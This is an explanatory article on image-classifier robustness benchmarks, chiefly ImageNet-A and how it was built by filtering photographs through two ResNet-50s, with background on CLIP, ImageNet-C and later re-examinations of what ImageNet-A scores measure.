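# Benchmarks for natural adversarial examples in vision: ImageNet-A, RTA-100 and LangAdv

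## Background: image classifiers, distribution shift and natural adversarial examples

A natural adversarial example is an image that causes a computer-vision model to err even though nobody altered its pixels to fool the model. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes photographs of a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Researchers gather such images into test sets, or benchmarks, to measure how well a model performs on images unlike those in its training data. ImageNet-A (2019), RTA-100 (2023) and LangAdv (2026) are three such benchmarks, each made up of a different kind of image.

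### ImageNet, top-1 accuracy and ResNet-50

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a list. For much of the 2010s, the standard list came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had grown to about 14 million by August 2014. Most papers use "ImageNet" to mean the smaller dataset for a yearly competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers searched the web for each class name in several languages, then paid crowd workers to confirm that the object was in the picture. The labels are fairly clean (a hand check of 1,500 test images found five errors), but some classes are more specific than others, and about 120 are breeds of dog.

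Each photograph has one correct label, even if it shows several things. A classifier scores every class, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class scores highest. Top-1 error is 100% minus top-1 accuracy. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would reach 0.1% top-1 accuracy.

ResNet-50 became the standard classifier of the late 2010s. It comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, who were working on an odd problem: neural networks got worse when engineers added layers. Their plain 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54% on ImageNet, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one, and it did worse on the training images too, so overfitting could not be the explanation. Their remedy was to add the input of each small block of layers back onto its output,

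$$y = F(x) + x,$$

so that the layers in the block only have to compute a correction $F(x)$ to what came in. If no correction helps, training can push $F$ towards zero. With this change the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version. Its last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per class, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give its top-1 error on clean ImageNet photographs as 23.9%, which is an accuracy of about 76%.

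### Distribution shift and the older tests for it

That 76% applies to photographs gathered in much the same way as the training set, but the images a classifier is used on are rarely so similar. If a company trains a bird-identification app on sharp summer close-ups from bird-watchers' websites, and a user points it in November at a wet robin behind a rain-streaked window, the bird and its correct label are the same, but the image is unlike anything in the training data. A distribution shift is a difference of this sort between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested or used on. Hendrycks and colleagues mention bad weather and half-hidden objects as ordinary cases, and they cite earlier work by Recht and others, which found that ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups.

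Before natural adversarial examples, researchers mostly tested robustness in two ways. The first works on the pixels directly. The tester starts from an image that the classifier gets right, computes for every pixel which direction of change would most damage the correct answer, moves all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. A bound keeps the total change small. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, gives the usual bound as 8/255, meaning that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255; larger changes could alter the label that a person would give. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct label, $D$ for the source of the images and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The quantity of interest is then

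$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255\,\big].$$

The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers cannot try every $\delta$, so they report accuracy under the strongest attack they have.

This worst-case test is severe, but only within its tiny bound. Rain on a window changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a model could withstand every permitted perturbation and still misclassify the robin. Basart also doubts that the test represents real attacks, since it assumes an attacker who has full access to the model and can write altered pixel values directly into its input.

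The second method uses synthetic corruptions: software degrades ordinary test photographs in ways that cameras and weather might. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known set, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall under noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Here the measure is an average over corruptions $c$ from a set $C$, with no search for the worst case:

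$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

For their main score, they divided a network's errors on each corruption type by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averaged the resulting percentages over the 15 types. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Relative to AlexNet, it did best on changes of brightness (57) and worst on frosted-glass blur (89). However, much of this improvement came from higher accuracy on clean photographs. When they counted only the extra errors that corruption added, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets.

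*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations. ImageNet-P, a companion set by Hendrycks and Dietterich, does shift and rotate images, but only in very small steps, to test whether the prediction changes from one step to the next. Their definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but the published ImageNet-C score weights all 15 types equally, so frosted glass counts as much as fog regardless of the user's circumstances.

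### Shortcuts

Both methods are limited by starting from existing test photographs, because the altered images keep whatever regularities those photographs have.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the object. The standard example is the grass in photographs of cows, most of which show green pasture. Training adjusts a network only according to whether its labels are correct, and a patch of green helps with that about as well as horns and hooves do. If 95 of every 100 cow photographs had grass in them and hardly any photographs of other classes did, a classifier that relied on grass alone could label about 95% of the test cows correctly, because the test photographs come from the same sort of source as the training photographs. The same classifier would fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

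Hendrycks and colleagues take the example from earlier work by Geirhos and others, and conclude that shortcuts make test scores too optimistic. Adding blur does little to reveal this because a blurred cow still stands in a blurred pasture. The tester needs different photographs, preferably ones in which the shortcut cue is missing or points to the wrong class.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

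ResNet-50 can only assign an image one of its 1,000 labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a newer type of model without a fixed list of labels. CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The OpenAI team trained both on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, they compared every image with every text, over a billion combinations, and adjusted the encoders so that true pairs got similar vectors and mismatched pairs got dissimilar ones.

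Nothing in this training mentions a list of classes. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes each candidate class into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the phrases, encodes the image, and picks the phrase whose vector lies closest to the image's. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model has had no training examples set aside for the task. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of class $i$ among $n$ candidates as

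$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, x)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\cos(w_j, x)/\tau)}.$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image vector and $w_i$ is the text vector of class $i$. The cosine similarity $\cos(w_i,x)$ is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates classes with similar scores. Exponentiating and dividing by the sum is the softmax step again.

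Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, with a floor equivalent to 0.01. The example below shows the results at that floor for a photograph of a dog, using three candidate classes and invented similarities.

| Class text | Cosine similarity | Divided by τ = 0.01 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 95.0% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
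| a photo of a mouse | 0.21 | 21 | 0.2% |

The exponentials are in the ratio 1 to 0.050 to 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column. The low temperature puts the top probability near 1 even though the similarities are close together. With $\tau$ at 0.07, the same similarities would give only 48%, 31% and 20%.

The formula also turns a small lead for the wrong label into a high probability. Azuma and Matsui show a photograph of a dog with a yellow tag that reads "mouse", which CLIP classified as a mouse. If the written word raised the similarity for "mouse" to 0.28 while "dog" fell to 0.26 and "cat" to 0.22, the formula would give "mouse" a probability of 88%. Researchers call it a typographic attack when a word in the scene leads a model to name that word instead of the object.

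The probabilities also depend on which candidates the tester offers. If "dog" is removed from the table, the model labels the same photograph a cat, with a probability of 95%. Wording matters too, but less. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before the class name, and by a further 3.5 by averaging over 80 phrasings. Their best model matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 76.2% top-1 accuracy, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training images.

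### Natural adversarial examples and the question of coverage

"Adversarial" normally implies an attacker who designs an input to cause a mistake. For a natural adversarial example, someone finds, stages or generates a scene that causes the mistake, but doesn't alter the pixels of the resulting image. Basart likens this to a hypothetical "adversarial photographer", who may choose any viewpoint but has to take a real photograph. An image is adversarial only relative to a particular model, since CLIP may correctly classify an image that ResNet-50 gets wrong. When images chosen against one model are also misclassified by others, researchers call this transfer.

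Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on all three benchmarks, which use the word "natural" more or less loosely, in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from the web, in 200 ImageNet classes, that two versions of ResNet-50 misclassified. RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, each with a misleading written label physically attached. LangAdv, which Jia and colleagues made, contains images of ten kinds of animal, generated from text descriptions that a search procedure selected for causing errors.

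Among the limitations of their audit, Jia and colleagues note that these benchmarks "do not exhaust the full space of real-world adversarial conditions". They leave open how much is missing. A condition, in this context, is any describable circumstance of an image, such as fog, clutter, an odd pose or a written label. Suppose one could sort all images into non-overlapping conditions, and let $a_c$ be a model's accuracy under condition $c$. If that condition makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the images in use and a share $q_c$ of the test set, then

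$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c, \qquad A_{\text{test}} = \sum_c q_c\, a_c.$$

A model that is right 90% of the time in clear air and 50% of the time in fog scores 88% on a test set where 5% of the images are foggy. On a harbour camera where 40% of the images are foggy, its accuracy is 74%. If the test set has no foggy images, the model scores 90%, and the score doesn't measure how well it handles fog. These calculations assume that foggy test images are as hard as foggy images in use, which is false for a test set that contains only images that a model misclassified.

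Coverage can therefore mean two things. In the weak sense, a test set covers a condition if it contains any images of it ($q_c > 0$). In the strong sense, the condition must also be about as common in the test set as in use ($q_c \approx \pi_c$). Nobody assembled ImageNet-A, RTA-100 or LangAdv to match the frequencies of any particular use, so strong coverage would be a coincidence. It is uncertain which conditions they cover even weakly, and whether a model's results on those conditions are evidence of how it would perform on the missing ones.

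## ImageNet-A, 2019 to 2021: how the images were collected and filtered

Hendrycks and colleagues gathered photographs for ImageNet-A class by class, ran two networks on them, deleted every photograph that either network recognised, and chose the final set by hand from the rest. They did not plan which conditions, such as fog or odd poses, the set would contain. The first version of the set appeared in 2019, and they presented the final paper in June 2021 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Basart, one of the five authors, describes the manual work in more detail in his dissertation.

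### Adversarial filtration

Adversarial filtration means running a chosen model, the filter model, over a large pool of candidate images and keeping only those it gets wrong. This project used it mainly to remove images that a network can classify using shortcuts. Suppose a network associates wood with nails because photographs of nails often show wood. If it correctly labels a picture of a nail in a plank, the filter deletes the picture, whether or not the network used the nail itself to identify it. A picture of a nail on blue cloth stays in the pool if the network gets it wrong. Over thousands of photographs, this leaves a pool in which the network's usual cues tend to be missing or misleading.

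However, the filter removes every photograph that the network classifies correctly, even those it recognized by the object's shape. It also exposes only that network's shortcuts.

Researchers in language processing were already using a gentler version of the method to build test sets. *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, used an algorithm called AFLite. It uses a language model to turn each puzzle into a vector, then trains many linear classifiers, each on a different random part of the data. The puzzles that these classifiers solve most reliably probably contain wording that gives away the answer, so AFLite discards them and starts another round. A 2018 method by Zellers and others worked on the same principle but took far more computing time because it had to retrain a model in every round.

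AFLite removes the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A, as Basart points out, keeps only the hardest, so accuracy falls further on ImageNet-A. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied AFLite to ImageNet's validation photographs, and the strongest model's accuracy fell by nearly 21 percentage points. On ImageNet-A, the accuracy of DenseNet-121, a standard network, fell by about 90 points.

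### The 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that mistakes among them would be egregious. They argue that mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier does little to show a fault in a classifier, compared with mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. The final list includes only five of ImageNet's roughly 120 dog breeds.

ImageNet-A also leaves out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), coarse ones ("spiral") and ones that are often the background to something else ("valley"). Other classes were dropped because they overlap. A photograph of a honeycomb, for example, is likely to have bees in it, which would make two labels correct. The final list includes "bee" but not "honeycomb", "bee house" or "bee eater", and it excludes all of "sink", "medicine cabinet", "pill bottle" and "band-aid".

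Animals make up 75 of the 200 classes, from stingray to African elephant. The others include ambulance, banjo, toaster, manhole cover, guacamole and volcano. Some fairly similar pairs remain, such as Persian cat and lynx, but the classes are generally different enough that a wrong answer is rarely a near miss. As a result, ImageNet-A barely tests whether a model can tell similar species or breeds apart, which is what a bird-identification app mostly has to do.

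### Downloads, two networks and twenty crops

ImageNet had too few test photographs for this kind of filtering, and some classes would have had no images left after the first round. The team instead collected images from iNaturalist, a website with millions of user-labelled wildlife photographs, from Flickr, where users tag photographs of all kinds, and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. They used the labels and tags to assign each image a provisional class.

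The team filtered the images with two ResNet-50 networks. Basart says they chose ResNet-50 simply because it was widely used. Both networks had been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team then trained the first one further on the 200 chosen classes. They left the second unchanged but read only its outputs for those 200 classes. The two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes.

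Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. By convention these are the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. One correct answer among the twenty was enough for the team to remove the photograph, and so was a probability above 15% for the correct class from either network. Let $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ be the crops of a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$, let $f_m$ be the top answer of network $m$, and let $p_m(y\mid x)$ be the probability it assigns to the correct class. The photograph survived only if

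$$f_m(x_k)\neq y \ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,10 \quad\text{and}\quad p_m(y\mid x)\le 0.15, \qquad \text{for both } m=1,2.$$

The first rule removes photographs that a network misclassifies only because of unlucky framing. The second removes near misses, such as a Persian cat to which the network assigns 50% "lynx" and 40% "Persian cat". Jia and colleagues reduce the filter to the 15% threshold in their formula, but the two rules aren't equivalent. With 200 classes sharing the probability, the correct class can rank first with only 12%, and only the crop rule then deletes the photograph.

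Some confusions, meaning pairings of a particular correct class with a particular wrong label, turned up far more often than others. Hendrycks and colleagues single out Persian cat and lynx as a frequent one. To get a wide variety of errors, they drew up a shortlist on which any one confusion could appear at most 15 times. An error that occurred a thousand times in the downloads therefore got no more places on the shortlist than one that occurred fifteen times.

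### Selection by hand

Graduate students then worked through the shortlists over several months. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one class, and Basart explains that such pictures are hard to exclude with the usual annotation techniques. The students therefore memorised the classes to help them notice a second one in a picture. They looked for "high-quality" images, by which Basart means images with a single, recognisable instance of the right class. They selected 7,500 images, an average of 37.5 per class.

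In this step, the students rejected scenes that contained several of the listed objects, although such scenes are common in kitchens and streets. They also had reason to reject any photograph in which fog, darkness or distance hid the object from them as well as from the networks, so ImageNet-A can include foggy photographs only if a student could still see the object.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

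Hendrycks and colleagues give full counts for one class, the dragonflies, which came from iNaturalist.

| Stage | Photographs | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 81,413 | 100% |
| Left after the basic filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| On the shortlist | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Kept by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

If the cap of 15 photographs per confusion worked as described, the networks gave the 1,452 shortlisted dragonfly photographs at least 97 different wrong labels, nearly half of the other classes on the list. The last cut was a choice, since the students could have kept hundreds more photographs.

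These counts also show why accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't measure how often a model fails in the world. The two filter networks must score 0% on the 80 dragonflies, however good they are, because the team deleted every photograph the networks got right. Yet the basic filter had removed 89% of the downloads because the networks could handle them on at least one crop.

For any other model, the score is a conditional probability: the chance that the model is right, given that two ResNet-50s were wrong and a student picked the photograph. Take an invented model that correctly labels 98% of the dragonflies the filter removed and 2% of those it left. Its accuracy on all the downloads would be

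$$0.89\times 98\% + 0.11\times 2\% \approx 87.4\%.$$

A second model that gets 10% of the leftover dragonflies right, five times as many, would reach 88.3% overall. The two models would score very differently on an ImageNet-A-style test, but a user uploading dragonfly photographs would hardly notice the difference. The 11% share is also specific to what people post on iNaturalist, and another source of photographs would have a different share. It includes photographs that survived the filtering because a user had mislabelled them or because the insect was too small to make out.

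### The failure modes

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and described the kinds of mistake they noticed. Many come from background shortcuts, like the pasture behind the cows. Besides wood and nails, they mention hummingbird feeders that led to the answer "hummingbird", leafy branches that led to "capuchin" (a monkey), snow that led to "shovel" and dumpsters that led to "garbage truck".

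In other cases the error comes from the object itself. One network labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture had no pumpkin or carved face. A black and white dragonfly was labelled a skunk, which the authors attribute to over-reliance on colour and texture. They also describe networks applying concepts too broadly, labelling shadows as sundials, tricycles as bicycles, and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators. Basart adds that networks labelled thin radiating lines as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders).

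In the photographs of the swimming alligator, the scene barely changed from one frame to the next, but the prediction jumped between unrelated classes. No single misleading cue explains these errors as well as snow explains the "shovel" prediction.

Basart supports some of these diagnoses with gradCAM heatmaps, which trace a prediction back to the parts of the picture that raised or lowered its score. A heatmap that highlights a bird feeder suggests that the feeder mattered, but painting out the feeder and running the network again would give better evidence. He does something close to this for colour, showing a picture that a network wrongly labelled "banana" with high confidence and then labelled correctly once the colours had been changed.

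The bigger gap is that Hendrycks and colleagues compiled their list of failures by browsing the images. They give examples of each kind of failure but don't say how many of the 7,500 images belong to it. ImageNet-A contains some images with misleading backgrounds, for example, but these could make up 5% or 50% of the set. We also can't tell from a higher score which kinds of failure a model has stopped making.

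### How far the images differ from ImageNet

To show that the photographs come from a different distribution, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One runs two sets of images through a trained network, takes the vector that a late layer produces for each image, and summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its vectors. The distance is

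$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

which is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Between ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet photographs it came to about 50. Between one set of ordinary ImageNet photographs and another it was about 1.

The FID of 50 indicates that the sets differ a lot, but the reasons are less clear. FID conventionally uses a network trained on ImageNet, and the team chose these photographs because such networks misclassify them. If one network represents a photograph of an alligator as something like a cliff, another may also give it an unusual vector. Part of the distance could therefore come from the selection of errors rather than from unusual weather, angles or settings. The distance also grows if some classes are more common in one set than in the other.

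The evidence on human accuracy is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues state in a single line that human accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 90%, and Jia and colleagues repeat the figure in 2026 without measuring it again. A high score is partly a result of the filtering, because students had already removed the images they could not recognise. The students also had an easier task than the classifier, because they only had to confirm that an image shortlisted as a dragonfly showed one, while the classifier had to pick "dragonfly" from 200 names.

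A proper test of human accuracy needs people who haven't seen the images. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports such a test on a cleaned-up variant of ImageNet-A. Its two annotators first had to score at least 90% on 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and they could look through training pictures of every class as they worked. The paper concludes that the images "are not that hard for humans". This supports the general claim, but a test with two annotators and a different selection of images can't confirm the original 90% figure for human accuracy.

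### What the first models scored

The filter networks score zero by construction, so the authors trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. Basart reports that it scored 2.17%, or about 163 of the 7,500 images. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

The new network had the same design as the filter, so a low score was expected. The low scores of quite different designs are more informative. Hendrycks and colleagues report 2.16% for DenseNet-121, 2.63% for VGG-16 (an older and simpler network) and 1.12% for SqueezeNet (a very small one). This transfer matters for security because an attacker without access to a classifier's workings could copy a scene known to fool other classifiers instead of computing a perturbation.

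The authors then tried a series of remedies, starting with adversarial training. Here the network trains on images that have been perturbed so as to raise its error as much as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, $L$ is the loss (a number that is large when the answer is wrong) and $\varepsilon$ is the bound on the perturbation $\delta$, at most 8/255 in these experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues used a ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, and trained it on the 200 classes alone. Ordinary training gave 1.31% on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training with a ten-step search for the worst $\delta$ gave 2.69%, a gain of about a hundred images, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 89.22% to 81.88%. Random noise in place of the search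 already gave 2.13% and cost almost nothing, so the adversarial part contributed less than half of a tiny gain. When the authors tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from other researchers, it did worse than the plain one, at 1.68%.

Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the photographs) did slightly better. The table gives Basart's results for ResNet-50, together with two attempts to pre-train the network on another dataset.

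| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| Textures transferred from paintings | 2.30% |
| AugMix: blends several alterations of one image | 3.8% |
| Cutout: hides a random region | 4.4% |
| MoEx: swaps feature statistics between images | 5.5% |
| Mixup: averages two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix: pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |
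| Pre-training on Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 1.56% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |

Hendrycks and colleagues had blamed many errors on texture, but repainting the training photographs so that texture no longer predicts the class raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Either texture matters less than the skunk-like dragonfly suggests, or repainting doesn't reduce reliance on texture in a way that carries over to real photographs. When they trained a ResNeXt-50 only on repainted images, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 1.31% to 2.09%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 65.87%.

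The researchers tested whether the networks failed only because they had never seen pictures like these. They trained the ResNet-50 that had scored 2.17% further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. Basart reports no clear improvement. Top-1 accuracy stayed below 2%, and the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring answers less than 5% of the time. This counts against ImageNet-A having one peculiar style that a model could learn from examples. It is weak evidence for anything stronger, because the training portion had only 6,000 images, or about 30 per class.

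Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, raised the score by 9.24 points, the largest gain in the table. But it used about ten times as much labelled data, and the network still got nearly nine in ten images wrong.

### Architecture against data

Changing the network's architecture produced the highest scores. Hendrycks and colleagues tested ResNets of three depths, alone and with two modifications. Squeeze-and-Excitation rescales a network's internal features based on the whole image. Res2Net replaces the standard blocks with ones that process features at several scales.

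| Design | 50 layers | 101 layers | 152 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2.17% | 4.72% | 6.05% |
| ResNet with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.17% | 8.55% | 9.35% |
| Res2Net | 14.59% | 21.84% | 22.4% |

Their best results came from DeiT, a family of transformers. These networks split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, whereas a ResNet combines information from small neighbourhoods, layer by layer. The smallest DeiT scored 7.25%, the middle one 19.1% and the largest 28.2%.

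A change to a model can improve accuracy much more on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to a 101-layer ResNeXt raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on ordinary images of the 200 classes, but by about ten points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is useful for comparing models because it is made of a filter model's errors and so leaves plenty of room for improvement, while the standard test leaves almost none.

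Basart concludes that some architecture changes improve robustness far more than data augmentation or ten times more labelled data, and that better architectures are therefore a promising path. The results support this only for Res2Net and the two larger DeiT models. CutMix alone took a ResNet-50 to 7.3%, which is better than adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to it or tripling its depth, and ImageNet-21K pre-training beat both of those changes by a wider margin. Even for Res2Net and DeiT, comparing published networks isolates the effect of architecture only if they all trained in the same way, and designers of new networks tend to update the training recipe too. The evidence against using more data comes from a single network and a single larger dataset.

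In 2021, the best model reported in the ImageNet-A paper still misclassified more than 70% of the images. Later models did better. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that 801 of 962 models scored below 30% on ImageNet-A, but that accuracy rises rapidly once a model passes 80% on ImageNet.

### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a model can recognise that a picture belongs to none of its known classes. They took ImageNet-22K, the larger collection behind the standard dataset, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. From these they chose 2,000 by hand, including pictures of verdigris, the green crust on old copper. The test mixes these images with 10,000 validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 known classes, and ranks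 them all by the model's highest class probability, lowest first, so the unfamiliar images should come first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar and recall is the share of unfamiliar images that are flagged. A random ranking scores about 16.67%, the proportion of unfamiliar images in the mix. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance, and the largest DeiT reached only 24.8%. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50 to 21.86%, although Basart discounts this gain because that dataset overlaps with the test images.

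## What an ImageNet-A score measures: re-examinations from 2020 on

Hendrycks and colleagues took a higher score on ImageNet-A to mean better robustness to unusual scenes. From 2020 on, other researchers compared ImageNet-A with unfiltered datasets, cropped its photographs and filtered other data in similar ways. They found several other reasons why a score might rise.

### Effective robustness and the bend at ResNet-50

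A model that gets better at classifying photographs in general will usually get better at classifying unusual ones too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) wanted to separate that general improvement from robustness. In their example, one model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but they would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14.

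To measure this, they tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on the standard photographs and on various shifted sets. Of these, 78 were standard models, trained on ImageNet's training set without any technique meant to improve robustness. For such models, standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the ImageNet test set with new photographs, the fit was almost perfect. Taori and colleagues use the fitted line as a baseline $\beta$, where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with standard accuracy $x$. They fit it on a log-odds scale, which amounts to

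$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = m\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + k,$$

with $m$ and $k$ chosen to match the standard models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above or below the baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

If standard models with 80% and 90% accuracy typically reached 65% and 78% on the shifted test (invented figures), the first model in the example would have an effective robustness of +10 points and the second −2. A technique that lowers both accuracies can still raise effective robustness ($\rho$) if it lowers standard accuracy more, but such a technique is useless. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's shifted accuracy after adding the technique.

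A single line didn't fit the ImageNet-A results, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among models with higher standard accuracy, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs of the same classes came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute the change in slope to the filtering.

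A simple model shows why filtering would have this effect. Suppose one could rank all the downloaded photographs from easy to hard, and that every classifier got right all those up to some point in the ranking and none beyond it. Let $a$ be a classifier's accuracy on the whole pool and $a_F$ the filter model's. On the photographs that the filter leaves, the classifier's accuracy is

$$A_{\text{filtered}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a-a_F}{1-a_F}\right).$$

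A classifier weaker than the filter scores zero, however much weaker it is. A stronger one gains $1/(1-a_F)$ points for every extra point of accuracy on the pool. The basic filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, and with $a_F = 0.89$ each extra point on the pool adds about 9 points on the remainder. This is close to the measured slope, but the match is partly luck because Taori and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs rather than the downloads. Real classifiers differ in which photographs they misclassify, so the weaker ones score 1% to 3% instead of zero.

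In one early result, adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to a 101-layer ResNeXt raised accuracy by less than one point on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-A, *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* reports a rise from 5.85% to 14.17%, or about 8 points. Most of that rise, which looked like a large gain in robustness, is what the slope predicts for any improvement to a model already past ResNet-50.

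The steep slope also means that models catch up quickly. On unfiltered sets, the initial drop in accuracy is smaller, but later models improve slowly. In the best case that Taori and colleagues report on ImageNetV2, a model trained with 300 million extra images narrowed the gap from 8.6 points to 7.5. They conclude that filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift, citing a precedent in language processing. When SWAG, a filtered set of questions about everyday situations, came out in 2018, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

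Training recipes also complicate the comparison between architectures. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 published architectures under the same settings. The five most accurate on ImageNet-A were, in order, Swin-B (a transformer), ResNeXt-101, Swin-S (a smaller transformer), RegNetX-6400M and ResNet-152. Four of those were also among the five most accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. With equal training, the top of the ImageNet-A ranking mostly followed standard accuracy and included a plain ResNet. This weakens the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues in the ImageNet-A paper that better architectures are a promising path to robustness.

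### Backgrounds and object size

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, by Xiao Li and colleagues, attributes the difficulty of ImageNet-A photographs to their backgrounds. The stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A were often smaller than those in ImageNet, in more cluttered scenes, and in odd places, such as a stingray on a beach. Li and colleagues also drew heatmaps of ResNeXt-50's predictions on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. The model classified 6 correctly. In about 70% of the other 94, the region that drove the prediction didn't overlap the object.

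Li and colleagues tested the idea by turning object detectors into classifiers. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence. They took the label of the most confident box as the answer. A detector built on ResNet-50 scored 10.23% on ImageNet-A, against 3.91% for ResNet-50 itself at the same image size. For ResNeXt-101, the score rose from 7.43% to 22.31%. Their best detector, built on EfficientNet-B7, a much stronger network, reached 53.95%, up from 44.70%. The detectors had also learned from hand-drawn boxes, which the classifiers never saw, so we can't credit the whole gain to removing the background.

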